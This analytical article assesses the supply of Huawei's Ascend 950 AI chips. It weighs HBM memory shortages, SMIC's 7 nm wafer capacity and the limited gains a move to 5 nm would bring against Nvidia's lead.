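HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the logic die and connects to it through thousands of short wires. AI processors need it because, when a language model writes an answer, they reread much of the model from memory for every word or part of a word. If each reading is 100 GB, the 950DT, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, can do at most 40 readings a second. The 950PR, with 1.6 terabytes per second, can do 16. A processor can serve many users with each reading, but faster logic wouldn't raise either limit.

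Reading a user's prompt takes more arithmetic per byte of data than generating the reply. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which lets the company save scarce HBM for the 950DT.

China stocked up on HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis counts 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. That was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of the stacks to run out in 2026.

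The Chinese memory maker CXMT is supposed to fill the gap. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM alone would support only about a million H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output. Huawei also has to share this memory with other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, which needs SMIC's wafers too.

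### Are 7 nm wafers scarce as well?

SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck, and the arithmetic supports this if only AI chips are counted. A million Ascend 950s a year would need two million dies. At the earlier figure of 19 good dies per wafer, that would take about 8,800 wafers a month. With 0.2 defects per square centimeter instead of 0.5, it would take only about 2,650. Both numbers are well below China's probable 7 nm capacity of 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

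But Huawei's executives now describe a shortage of chipmaking capacity too. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, admitted that China's advanced capacity can't meet demand for both phone and AI chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Eric Xu, a rotating chairman, said Ascend supply fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to produce more.

Phone chips could explain the conflict. If Huawei needs 40 million phone processors a year (an illustrative figure) and SMIC gets 225 good ones from each wafer, they take about 15,000 wafers a month. Adding a million Ascends at the poorer yield brings the total to nearly 24,000, which is above Nikkei's estimate of China's capacity but well within SemiAnalysis's. Huawei could also free wafers for AI by making fewer phone chips. SemiAnalysis sees no strategic reason for it to make any, since other Chinese phone brands can still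 buy from TSMC, though Yu's business would presumably disagree.

Chip prices show the effect of memory more clearly. Huxiu reports that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, and that the 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan early in 2026 to more than 80,000. The main reason was the rising cost of HBM.

### How much of the gap with Nvidia comes from the node?

McGuire makes the strongest case that the node is decisive. In late 2025 he estimated that China's best AI chip had 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one, and he expected that share to fall to 4 percent by the end of 2027, based on both makers' roadmaps. He attributes the widening gap to China's dependence on 7 nm while American designers move to newer processes.

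Moving to 5 nm would do little to close the speed gap between Huawei's AI chips and Nvidia's. If Huawei's 2027 chip had 22 percent more transistors and gained speed in proportion, it would be about 5 percent as fast as Nvidia's instead of 4 percent. Even TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips, is only about twice as dense as N+3, so most of the 25-fold gap must come from other things, such as larger packages, better designs and higher power.

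Nvidia's H100 is a useful check because TSMC makes it on a 5 nm-class process and its 814 mm² die is about as big as the 950's two logic dies combined. The H100 does about twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as the 950. The difference in density accounts for a factor of about 1.2, which leaves about 1.6 for everything else. The process also accounts for some of that remainder, because a more efficient chip can run faster before it overheats.

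Power savings are a fairly weak argument for 5 nm. A processor that draws 600 W all year uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $420 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 20 percent saving would be worth $84 a year on a processor that may sell for around $20,000. At 600 W each, all 1.5 million Ascends in the 2026 estimate would draw 0.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and China can build more power plants without ASML's equipment.

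Huawei can also compensate for weak chips by linking more of them, as AsiaOne notes, provided they can exchange data fast enough. This takes good software as well as good networking, and a 5 nm process wouldn't fix Huawei's software. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

McGuire mentions military uses such as autonomous weapons and simulations of nuclear and hypersonic systems, but he doesn't link them to Ascend chips or to 5 nm in particular. A simulation center can run on thousands of 7 nm processors. Drones have much less room for batteries and cooling, so they would benefit more from the efficiency of 5 nm chips. They also need only small chips in fairly small numbers, which SMIC could supply even with a poor yield.

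The process node will matter more as memory becomes less scarce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, it expects Nvidia's lead to shrink to 11 times in memory supply but grow to 9 times in computing power per gigabyte. Huawei would then have good reason to want denser logic, but N+4 would at best reduce that ninefold gap to about 7.4 times.
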